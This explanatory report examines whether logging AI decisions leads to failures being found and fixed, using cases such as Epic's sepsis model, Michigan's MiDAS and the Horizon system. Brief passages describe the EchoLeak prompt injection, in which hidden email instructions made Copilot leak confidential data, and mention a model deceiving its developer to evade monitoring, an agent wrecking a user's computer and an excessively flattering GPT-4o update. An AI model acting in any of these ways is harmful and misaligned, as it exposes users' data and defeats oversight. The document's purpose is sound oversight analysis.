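# Whether logging AI decisions leads to failures being detected and corrected

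## The steps between a log and a correction

Hospitals, banks and public agencies increasingly use software to make decisions, or to advise the people who make them. This software can automatically record what it receives, does and produces in a log as it runs. For a log entry to lead to a correction, someone has to look at it, see that something went wrong, and then either fix the fault or tell someone who can. People often argue that logs make machine mistakes easier to find and correct than human ones, but that depends on how often someone takes these steps.

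For example, Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that monitors patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. It released a revised version in 2022. Each version scores a patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score passes the hospital's threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores from 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems with what happened to the patients.

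During a patient's first hour, the revised model cannot produce a reliable score until the laboratory has returned a complete blood count, a routine test. Patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30.1% at another, the University of Michigan. The model is probably also weaker on patients who develop sepsis in hospital than on those who arrive with it, though Wong and colleagues inferred this from differences between the sites and did not test it directly.

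A hospital could store every score this model produced and still not know which patients with sepsis had received low scores, because a low score looks the same in the log whether the patient had sepsis or a sprained ankle. The hospital can distinguish these cases only by comparing each score with the later diagnosis. That requires an outcome link, a connection between a logged decision and what later happened to the person or thing it concerned.

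Recorded failures can go unnoticed for a long time, as they did with the first version of Epic's sepsis model. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion*, hundreds of US hospitals deployed it before any independent evaluation. When researchers evaluated it across 38,455 hospitalizations, about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. It had also missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67%, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Clinicians are in no position to notice such failures, according to the review, because they see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge performance across a population. Someone has to check the model's performance across patients, and many hospitals don't. In 2024, 58.1% of the hospitals in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* evaluated and monitored their models after putting them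 into use.

### Failures, incidents and signals

A failure is a wrong or harmful decision or action by the system, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A failure that someone notices is an incident if it caused harm or could have. An incident that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss, such as when the sepsis model gives an infected patient a low score but a nurse spots the infection in time.

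Lawmakers and researchers disagree about whether near misses should count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, limits AI incidents to events that led to harm, and the EU's AI Act does much the same with its category of "serious incident". The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes "near harm" events. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, falls between these. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has yet been harmed. The wider definition is better for finding faults, because a near miss can expose the same fault as a fatal incident with much less harm. Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted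 system for collecting near misses, although other high-risk fields treat collecting them as a formal part of detection.

An incident report is an account of an incident sent to someone outside the team that runs the system, such as the maker or a regulator. Underreporting is the gap between the incidents that occur and those that people report.

A signal is a pattern in reports or logs strong enough to suggest a fault in the product rather than chance. One missed patient is rarely a signal. Wong and colleagues judged the sepsis model at thresholds that caught 60% of the cases they scored, so even a model working as expected would miss many patients. Forty missed patients who all lacked a blood count would suggest a fault.

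Finally, a recall is the removal or correction of a product already in use, so a software update can be a recall.

### From record to check

Six things have to happen before anyone has reason to trust that a failure has been corrected. The system records the failure, someone notices it, and someone reports it. Whoever receives the reports recognises that they point to a fault, the maker corrects it, and someone checks that the correction worked.

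Epic's sepsis model went through roughly these steps, though not strictly in order. The scores existed from 2018. Researchers published the first external validation in 2021, and Epic released a revised version in 2022, but several of the studies confirming the original problem came out only after that. In 2026, Wong and colleagues found that the new version outperformed the old one at all four health systems they studied. According to Epic's own figures from August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

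An operator who notices a failure may be able to fix it directly, without reporting it to anyone. For example, a hospital whose sepsis model misses too many patients can lower its alert threshold. The choice of threshold matters, since the one that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. But lowering it would add false alarms to the 21 to 35 alerts that staff already had to handle for each case of sepsis arising within 12 hours. It would also not help patients who have no reliable score, for whom the hospital would have to draw blood sooner. And if the hospital does not report the fix, other hospitals with the same problem will not learn from it.

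The process can also start without a log. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes a silicone breathing tube, which records no data. In 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator, wrote to health care providers about reports that the tube was failing to ventilate patients. Two days later the manufacturer sent its customers a safety notice. In July 2024, after receiving 77 complaints in a little over four years, the manufacturer told them to stop using the tube. Complaints matter for software too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

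### The log route as a formula

Leave complaints aside for a moment and consider only the route that starts from the log. The share of failures that end in a working correction is then

P = r × n × [d + (1 − d) × p × s] × c

The square bracket covers the two ways a noticed failure can move towards correction. Either the operator fixes it directly (d), or it is among the remainder (1 − d) and needs both a report (p) and a recognised signal (s). The values in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

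| Term | The share it stands for | Invented value | P if this term alone rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | failures that the system records | 0.95 | 13.8% |
| n | recorded failures that someone notices | 0.3 | 43.7% |
| d | noticed failures that the operator fixes directly | 0.5 | 22.8% |
| p | the other noticed failures that someone reports | 0.3 | 17.1% |
| s | reported failures that someone recognises as a signal | 0.5 | 14.8% |
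| c | corrections that work | 0.8 | 16.4% |

If there are 1,000 failures, the system records 950 of them and people notice 285. Operators try to fix about 143 of these directly. People report about 43 of the remaining 143 or so, and about 21 of those reports lead someone to recognise a signal. That makes roughly 164 attempted corrections, of which 131 work, so P is about 13%.

Perfect recording would raise this by less than one percentage point. Doubling the share that people notice would double it, to about 26%. This contrast comes partly from the choice of numbers, since a recording rate that starts at 0.95 has almost no room to grow. Better logging would be the obvious first step in a system that recorded only a fifth of its failures, but it helps very little when software already stores nearly everything.

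In this example, P depends heavily on the direct fix. If d is zero, as it would be for a product that its users cannot alter, P falls to 3.4%.

The formula is crude. It has no term for the final check, because checking is how anyone finds out what c is. It optimistically assumes that every recognised signal leads to an attempted correction. The terms can also affect one another. People presumably notice the easy failures first, so doubling n might bring in harder ones that fewer operators can fix. Raising p, by contrast, probably raises s, because a pattern that is invisible in five reports may be plain in fifty. Most seriously, the formula omits future failures. P counts failures one by one, but a single recognised signal can lead a maker to remove a fault everywhere and so prevent thousands of future failures. A direct fix at one hospital can't do that, so P understates the value of a report.

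### How the United States tracks faulty medical devices

Measurements of these shares are scarce for AI, where Sidhu and colleagues found no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting. Medical devices are the best-measured comparison, because US law has for decades required companies and hospitals to report certain device failures, and the FDA publishes the reports.

According to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, a manufacturer must report when it learns that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again, which includes some near misses. Importers have similar duties. Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics must report suspected device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries usually to the manufacturer alone. They need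 not report malfunctions. Doctors' offices have no duty to report, and individual clinicians and patients may report voluntarily. If these rules applied to the sepsis model, a hospital that found the blood-count gap would have to report it only if it suspected that the gap had contributed to a death or serious injury.

Manufacturers have 30 calendar days to report, counted from the day they become aware of the relevant information "from any source", according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me*. Hospitals have 10 work days, under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me*. Manufacturers must file a faster, 5-day report when they have to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. European deadlines are tighter, at 2, 10 or 15 days depending on severity, according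 to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*. None of these deadlines limits the detection lag, the time from the first failure until someone responsible recognises it, because the count doesn't start until someone notices.

The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. FDA officials told GAO that they receive and review 2 to 4 million a year. According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, each entry has fields for any remedial action and for the dates when the event occurred, the manufacturer learned of it and the FDA received the report. This makes MAUDE useful to researchers, because anyone can calculate the delays. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for reports on all the products it regulates and scheduled it to replace MAUDE that May, though The Capitol Forum's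 *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE in July. The duty to report has not changed, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

Manufacturers nearly always start recalls voluntarily, and the FDA then assigns each recall to one of three classes by degree of danger. GAO counted 3,934 recalls begun in fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

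| Recall class | Danger from using the device | Example | Recalls, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Blood pump catheters that pierced the heart wall | 350 |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Joint replacement parts in defective bags that let them oxidise | 3,468 |
| III | Harm unlikely | Breathing circuit with the wrong expiry date on its packaging | 116 |

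The FDA closes a recall once it judges that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device, which is a weaker standard than showing that the fault is gone. Recalls often stay open for more than a year.

The FDA describes device reporting as passive surveillance, which means waiting for others to send in reports. Active surveillance means searching routine records for failures on a schedule. Some AI companies do this by running automated monitors over stored logs. Each method can supply information to the other. For example, MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, contains some reports that manufacturers compiled from patient registries, health records or insurance claims.

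Because MAUDE relies on passive surveillance, it lacks a denominator, the number of uses or decisions among which the failures occurred, and the FDA warns against using it to calculate or compare rates. Even the count of events is unreliable. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study of summary reports in which mislabelling alone hid nearly 12,000 events. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 MAUDE reports to 823 AI-based devices over 14 years, with fewer than five devices accounting for more than 98% of the reports. Without a denominator, they couldn't tell whether the other devices were safe, hardly used, or failing without anyone noticing. They add that the devices with the most reports may just have the most conscientious manufacturers.

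Most medical devices are physical, so correcting a fault may mean finding and replacing thousands of objects, some of them inside people, whereas a software maker can send out an update. The device record therefore probably makes correction look harder than it is for AI. The difference is one of degree, though. The FDA also regulates diagnostic software and insulin pumps whose faults may be in their code, and old software can stay in use too, as Epic's first sepsis model has at some hospitals.

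The other difference is that an AI system can log every use. There is no automatic record of the times a breathing tube worked, but a sepsis model can store every score it gives, which supplies the denominator for a failure rate that MAUDE lacks. This matters most for failures that Babic and colleagues say fit badly under "malfunction", such as a model that performs worse for one group of patients or degrades as the patient population changes. These failures don't produce a single event that a clinician could report. If the scores were linked to patient outcomes, a hospital could find such a pattern by querying its own records, provided it assigned someone to run the query.

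## The argument that machine decisions are easier to correct than human ones

The best-known argument that machine mistakes are easier to correct than human ones comes from research on discrimination. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan worked on one study that found racial bias among human recruiters and on another that found it in a medical algorithm. Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, a newspaper column, concluded that the algorithm's bias was both easier to discover and easier to fix. Mullainathan set out the argument at length with Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), and the same four restated it in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020). It has four premises:

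1. Whoever builds an algorithm has to specify what it should predict and which information it may use.
2. The operator can store the algorithm, its inputs and its decisions, and anyone with access can run a decision again with one input changed.
3. Investigators can therefore find faults that they could not find in a person's judgement.
4. One change to the code then corrects every later decision.

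A firm that wants software to rank job applicants has to choose an outcome to predict, such as sales, and supply records of past employees for the software to learn from. If the firm keeps the resulting rule, an investigator can test whether a rejected applicant would have got an interview if they had a high school diploma, and get an exact answer. A recruiter asked the same question can only guess, and may lie. Statistics on human hiring decisions often can't settle the matter either. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* gives the example of a firm that has hired ten people in five years and could plausibly have weighed twenty qualifications. That is too few decisions to tell whether the firm favoured one group over equally qualified members of another.

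Stored records can also expose deliberate bias. An outsider with the training data can train a second version of the software. If this version predicts much better than the firm's, the firm has either tampered with its software or built it badly.

The argument depends on access to the records, as its four proponents say explicitly. Mullainathan wrote in his column that it requires "proper regulation", which the United States did not have. Companies would have to store the data they used to build and test their algorithms, and a well-funded regulator would need trained auditors to examine it. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise wrote that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect if law and regulation changed, but that algorithms as then used could increase the risk of discrimination. Rambachan, Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan later made the condition more precise in a mathematical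 model. If firms disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, algorithms always reduce discrimination compared with a world in which humans make all the decisions. If firms disclose nothing, the regulator can do no better than treat algorithms much like human decision-makers.

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, apply the argument to US disparate impact law, under which a practice can be illegal if it harms a protected group without good reason, even if no one intended the harm. Plaintiffs must identify the particular practice that caused the harm. A class action against Walmart on behalf of 1.5 million people failed because thousands of managers had each used their own discretion. More recently, a federal court described screening software from the company Workday as a "unified policy" and let a nationwide action over it go forward.

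Kim and Eisler go too far when they call the outputs of algorithms deterministic, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. They reply that the pattern across many answers stays stable, and cite a study in which language models scored about 361,000 résumés and showed consistent racial and gender disparities. That is enough to establish bias against a group, but it is less help to a rejected applicant who wants to know what would have happened with a different name. Running the model again gives a range of answers rather than reproducing the original decision.

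### The recruiters and the health algorithm

To study recruiters, Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés and randomly gave half of them a distinctively Black name. They applied to 1,300 advertisements in Boston and Chicago, according to teaching slides from Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. The work took months of collecting advertisements, faxing résumés and setting up voicemail for the fictitious applicants. It showed bias on average, but it could not show that any particular firm was at fault and did not point to a remedy. In his column, Mullainathan describes the effect of implicit bias training as modest at best.

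The algorithm in the other study helped US health systems choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 and compared them with the patients' medical records. At the score that qualified a patient for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. If the algorithm had treated equally sick patients equally, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, rather than 17.7%.

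The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how sick the patient would be. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs.

This case supports the argument's premises well. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to a single choice, which nobody could do for the recruiters. They could also test alternatives, and they trained three new versions on the hospital's data, one each to predict total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the version that predicted total costs and 26.7% in the one that predicted chronic conditions.

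The fault was hard to detect even though the algorithm was openly designed to predict cost, as was standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms in 2016, including this one, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. This evaluation could not have found the problem, because Black and White patients with the same score did go on to cost about the same. Only someone who doubted that cost was the right objective and had health records to compare with the scores could have found it.

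Academics from outside the company found the bias, using access that they describe as rare. The manufacturer had data on 3,695,943 patients, far more than the academics had, but confirmed the bias only after they got in touch. The study does not give the date when the algorithm was first used. Since the earliest scores date from 2013 and Mullainathan was presenting the results by March 2019, the bias probably went undetected for at least five years.

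Doctors didn't close the gap. The hospital asked them to consider every patient above a lower cutoff score and gave them information from the patients' records. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%.

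The repair looked easy. In the manufacturer's data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new version that predicted a combination of health and cost cut the excess to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

It is less clear how widely health systems adopted the corrected algorithm. In March 2019, Mullainathan said in the talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* that the manufacturer was going to start rolling it out. In October, the *Science* paper described a rollout as a goal for a future round of development. In December, Mullainathan's column reported that the manufacturer had a prototype and that many health systems had accepted the researchers' offer of free help in building an unbiased algorithm. None of these accounts gives the number of hospitals or patients that moved to a corrected version. They show that the manufacturer could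 fix the algorithm, which largely supports the argument, but not that patients benefited.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million computer system, to handle claims and detect fraud. A 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation, republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, found that MiDAS issued fraud findings with no human review from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. It falsely accused at least 20,000 people. The state charged many of them tens of thousands of dollars and took money from wages and tax refunds, and some faced criminal charges. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed some of these and found that 93% of the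 findings were wrong.

The agency had received many of the documents that would have cleared people, but MiDAS could not use them. Documents that claimants faxed, for example, went into a separate archive that MiDAS could not read. Some records from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe apparently did not transfer properly, and others may have been lost for good.

Re-running a decision would not have exposed this kind of failure, because the document would still have been missing and MiDAS would have produced the same result. Someone had to compare the accusation with evidence from outside the system. Claimants often had that evidence, and an administrative law judge could weigh it against the accusation when they appealed.

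The judges noticed the problem fairly quickly. On 29 April 2014, about seven months after the automatic findings began, a judge threw out the case against a landscaping worker named Robert Kester. Kester had told the agency he had quit his job, and the agency's own representative conceded there had been no fraud. The judge blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". In July another judge wrote that MiDAS had been unable to read the relevant information. The agency's consultants also described problems with converted records in their May and September reports that year.

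The automatic findings continued for more than 15 months after the Kester ruling. If the false accusations came at a steady rate, about 14,000 of the 20,000 came after the ruling.

Each successful appeal corrected one decision but did not change the system. The rulings were similar to incident reports, since they described the failure and sometimes its cause, but the agency did not act on the pattern. Perhaps nobody there looked at the rulings together, or somebody did but could not get the system stopped. Officials refused to tell the Free Press how the false accusations had happened.

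According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so many could not appeal in time. The auditor also found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals. Innocent people are presumably more likely to appeal, so that figure alone would be weak evidence about the whole system, but the state's later review found almost the same error rate.

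In August 2015 the agency began requiring a person to verify each fraud finding. The Free Press investigation does not establish what prompted the change. Much of the pressure on record came from outside the agency. People whose cases had gone through the system sued. In 2016 the auditor published critical findings, and that December US congressman Sander Levin called for a review of all the automated cases. In 2017 the state agreed to what Bridge Michigan calls sweeping reforms.

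Michigan's experience partly supports the premise that one change can correct every later decision. A single change of procedure ended the fully automatic accusations, but it did nothing for people MiDAS had already accused, whose cases staff had to go back through. Staff also had to review about 28,000 findings in which a person had played some part. By May 2017 they had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Human involvement evidently did not guarantee a sound decision. The agency kept using MiDAS for years with human verification, and in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) it still listed its old computer system as due for replacement.

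### The Post Office's Horizon system

Correction took much longer in the United Kingdom. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches, and when Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held them responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

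Fujitsu kept detailed transaction records and a list of known errors in the software. The sub-postmasters could not see the full records or the list. They could hardly defend themselves in court, because English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and Fujitsu held much of that evidence.

It took a lawsuit by 555 claimants to get the technical records examined in detail. In December 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that errors in Horizon had created false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds more.

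Horizon's records failed to expose the fault, and the Post Office used them as proof against the people who were reporting it. A sub-postmaster's complaint that the figures were wrong was, in effect, an incident report, but the Post Office treated it as an attempt to cover up theft. Logs can slow correction when an organisation trusts them more than the person who disputes them.

### A fairer comparison with people

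Mullainathan's two studies differ in the researchers' access to data as well as in whether a person or a machine made the decision. The researchers studied recruiters from the outside, without seeing any personnel files, but had a hospital's own data when they studied the algorithm. Some of the contrast must come from that difference in access.

Human decisions become much easier to examine when people record them in a standard way. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York City police between 2008 and 2011. Officers had to record their reasons for each stop, and other details, on a standard form. Jung and colleagues used the earlier stops to estimate how likely each person in the later ones was to be carrying a weapon. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians about 15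 percentage points more often than White pedestrians who were equally likely to be armed. The estimates contain errors because officers could see things that the form did not record, but a large gap remained even when Jung and colleagues allowed for big errors.

An outsider can be just as helpless against an algorithm as against a recruiter. The plaintiff in the Workday case applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's platform and got none. Kim and Eisler point out that such applicants see only their own results and often don't know that an algorithm was involved.

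| Who decided | What someone without the records could learn | What someone with the records could learn |
|---|---|---|
| People | Recruiters favoured white-sounding names on average, but no particular firm was shown to be at fault | Jung and colleagues measured bias across 2.2 million police stops |
| Software | The Workday plaintiff knew of more than 100 rejections but not how other applicants had fared | Obermeyer and colleagues measured the bias and found its cause |

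Access to records therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference that Mullainathan observed. Nobody can repeat a police stop with only the pedestrian's race changed, or test a new way of thinking on an officer's last thousand stops before the officer adopts it. Obermeyer and colleagues could run equivalent tests on the health algorithm. A police force would then have to change the behaviour of thousands of officers, whereas a manufacturer can change what one program predicts. Software would keep these advantages even if people kept perfect records.

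The same uniformity makes failures more widespread. A biased recruiter affects one firm's applicants, and another recruiter may have different prejudices or none. A fault in a widely used program affects everyone it scores until somebody corrects it. A machine error can therefore do more harm than a human one, even if it is easier to fix, when people are slow to notice it.

A fair comparison also has to consider what happens when an organisation stops using the software. Mullainathan discussed Amazon, which abandoned a résumé-screening tool after it turned out to be biased against women. According to Mullainathan, the tool had learned from the company's past hiring decisions, so dropping it left the original human bias in place.

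Appeals are harder to fit into the comparison because they can correct decisions made by either people or software. In Michigan, they worked better than any other part of the process for people who managed to use them. But a judge who hears one case at a time has the same difficulty as a clinician who sees one sepsis alert at a time. A ruling can correct that case, but someone else has to work out how many others are like it.

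### Correctable and corrected

A failure is correctable if someone with the records and the authority could fix it, but it is corrected only once someone does. The four premises are about whether failures are correctable. Good records raise the share of failures that the system captures, and code that is easy to change raises the share of corrections that work. Good records also make it possible to notice many more failures, but they don't give anyone the job of looking for them or a reason to look.

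Kim and Eisler argue that few lawsuits over biased algorithms have succeeded, despite what they see as ideal evidence, mainly because the people affected can't see the data and much of the discrimination never comes to light. They propose letting testers send fictitious applications to algorithms and sue over the results, requiring employers, lenders and landlords to report outcomes by group, and giving regulators the right to see aggregate results. Each measure would let someone other than the operator look for failures, and would bring the United States closer to the conditions that Mullainathan and Kleinberg attached to the argument.

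Even a failure that everyone acknowledges can be hard to correct. Kim and Eisler warn that removing a racial disparity may require a redesign that takes race into account, which US courts increasingly treat as unconstitutional. Some repairs may avoid this problem, such as the new version of the health algorithm, which changed what the software predicted and still left race out of its inputs. Federal enforcement may also be lacking, since a June 2026 Justice Department memo indicated that the Trump administration would no longer pursue disparate impact claims, though a later administration could reverse this.

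None of the studies described here measures whether people correct machine errors more often than human ones. Mullainathan's comparison covers one human case and one machine case, and its evidence is mainly about how hard the bias was to find and fix. A direct test would take similar decisions by people and by software and establish independently which were wrong. It would then count how many errors of each kind the organisation had corrected a year later, and how many people the uncorrected errors had harmed in the meantime.

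Michigan comes closest to allowing such a test, because its agency reviewed both fully automatic findings and findings with some human involvement. The review found that 93% of the first group and 47.5% of the second were wrong, but these figures don't measure how many errors would have been corrected without a special review. The agency also did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so the difference in error rates may partly reflect which cases reached a person.

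## What a log must contain for a failure to be found

People consult logs either to explain a failure they already know about or to look for failures that nobody has noticed. Looking for unnoticed failures takes more information. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications, and a member of staff confirms or overrules each result. A useful log would hold something like this:

| Field | Question it answers | Example entry |
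|---|---|---|
| Input | What information did the system receive? | Income, debts, employment (blank) |
| Output | What did it produce? | Score 590, refuse |
| Version and configuration | Which system decided, and with what settings? | Model 3.2, cut-off 600 |
| Tool calls and permissions | What did it do, and what could it have done? | Fetched a credit report; had no power to send letters |
| Human action | Did anyone accept, change or overrule the output? | Officer confirmed the refusal |
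| Time | When did each step happen, and in what order? | 14:02, confirmed 14:03 |
| Outcome link | What happened afterwards? | Number of the loan account, if the bank opened one |

### Explaining a known failure

In *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), Mui, Sittig and colleagues propose that hospitals review AI failures the way surgeons review deaths and complications, in blameless meetings that reconstruct one case at a time. They list twelve fields for the reporting clinician to complete and ten more for an investigator.

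In one illustrative case, a doctor asks a language model about refilling a patient's methotrexate, an arthritis drug that is dangerous if taken daily instead of weekly. The records from the patient's previous clinic give no schedule, and the pill bottle says daily. The model recommends a daily dose. An investigator who saw only the output might conclude that the model had made up the schedule. With the input as well, the investigator can see that the model accepted a wrong label when the records had a gap, so the proposed remedies include an automatic check on methotrexate schedules and a step for verifying outside records.

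The clinician's form also has fields for what a safe answer would have been and what was wrong with the actual one. An automatic log can't contain either one, because both require a person's judgment. Until someone made that judgment, this case would have looked like a routine refill.

The investigator's fields cover the version and settings, whether the source data was incomplete or out of date, whether existing monitoring should have caught the failure, and how the tool's actual use compares with its approved use. A review can go ahead without this information, but Mui and colleagues want hospitals to record a missing log or unknown version as a weakness that may need correcting. There is little evidence for their scheme so far. Two of the authors classified five cases and agreed on all of them, and nobody has yet tested whether using the scheme prevents failures.

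AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, need a longer record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups: how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and errors in how it handled the task. It then matches each kind of information to the causes it can reveal. For example, text from outside sources helps identify the circumstances behind an incident, and a record of changes to the system helps identify faults in how developers built it.

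The paper's main example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. A log of outputs would show the data leaving. To find out why, an investigator would also need the email, the intermediate prompts and, ideally, the model's written reasoning. The reasoning is useful evidence about all three groups of causes, but it doesn't always match the process that produced the output.

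Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. A record of its tool calls would show what the agent did, and a record of its permissions would show why it was able to do it. The log also needs to include errors from the tools. A customer service agent may give generic advice because a limit on requests has blocked it from looking up an order, and without the error message this looks like a fault in the model.

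The version field in a log may need more than a number. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator would need a list of those changes as well as the version number. The organisation using a system may also modify it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital triage system that its supplier retrains overnight for about a month while the hospital's engineers make further changes without the supplier's oversight. The supplier's version number would not identify the system that scored a particular patient.

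The log should record the system's recommendation separately from the final human decision. If a loan officer overrules a bad refusal and the log stores only the approval, the record won't show the model's mistake. The log should also identify who made the final decision. A security standard quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) lists the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the decision as items to record. If the times show that officers routinely confirm refusals within seconds, the officers probably aren't reviewing them.

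### What 1,000 loan decisions leave unknown

Both sets of fields are mainly for use after someone has noticed a problem. Mui and colleagues ask about harm to the patient, but only in cases that have already come to light. The 18 kinds of information that Ezell and colleagues list don't include what later happened to the people affected.

Suppose the bank makes 1,000 loan decisions, granting 700 and refusing 300, and every field in the log is complete except the outcome link. As with the sepsis scores, no one can tell from the log which decisions were wrong.

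Now the bank links each loan to its repayment record and finds that 70 of the 700 borrowers defaulted. Count these as wrong approvals, although any lender expects some defaults and an individual one may just be bad luck. The 300 refusals have no repayment record, because there was no loan to repay. Some of these applicants would have repaid, and refusing them was also an error. The log is identical in each of these cases:

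| If this share of refused applicants would have defaulted | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 70 | 340 |
| 40% | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| 80% | 60 | 70 | 130 |

The true total could be anything from 70 to 370. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If the bank tightens its criteria, defaults will probably fall and the model will seem to have improved, even if most of the additional refusals were mistakes.

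The bank can get some of the missing information by lending to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. If it lends to 30 of the 300 and 12 default, the best estimate is that 180 of the 300 would have repaid, though the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 130 to 230. The 12 defaults lose the bank money and leave the borrowers with debts they couldn't pay.

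Cheaper sources of outcomes for refused applicants are less reliable. Some of these applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may know whether they repaid, but the other lenders presumably chose the safer ones. Loan officers may overrule some refusals, which also provides outcomes, but they will have picked the applicants who looked most promising, so the results don't carry over to the rest. Lowering the cut-off from 600 to 580 would add outcomes only for applicants who score between the two.

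This problem is less severe in some systems than in others. A hospital can check a sepsis model for missed cases as well as false alarms, because a patient can be diagnosed with sepsis whatever score the model gave. Even there, an alert may lead to early treatment that changes the outcome. The problem is worst when a negative decision prevents the event that would have tested it, as when an employer rejects an applicant and never sees them work.

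### Failures that no single entry shows

Some failures can't be seen in a single log entry, even when its outcome is known. Suppose the bank makes 700 loans a month and the share that default rises from 10% to 16% over a year. Monthly defaults would rise from 70 to 112, but each would look like an ordinary default. Only a comparison over time would show the increase.

| Failure | Aggregate that would show it | Fields needed |
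|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | Default rate by month of approval, among applicants with similar scores | Time, output, outcome |
| Worse performance for one group | Default rate by group, among applicants with the same score | Group, output, outcome |
| Faulty update | Approvals and defaults before and after the change | Version, time, outcome |
| Missing data | Share of applications with a blank field, by branch | Input, branch |
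| Advice that staff distrust | Share of outputs that staff overrule, by type of case | Output, human action |

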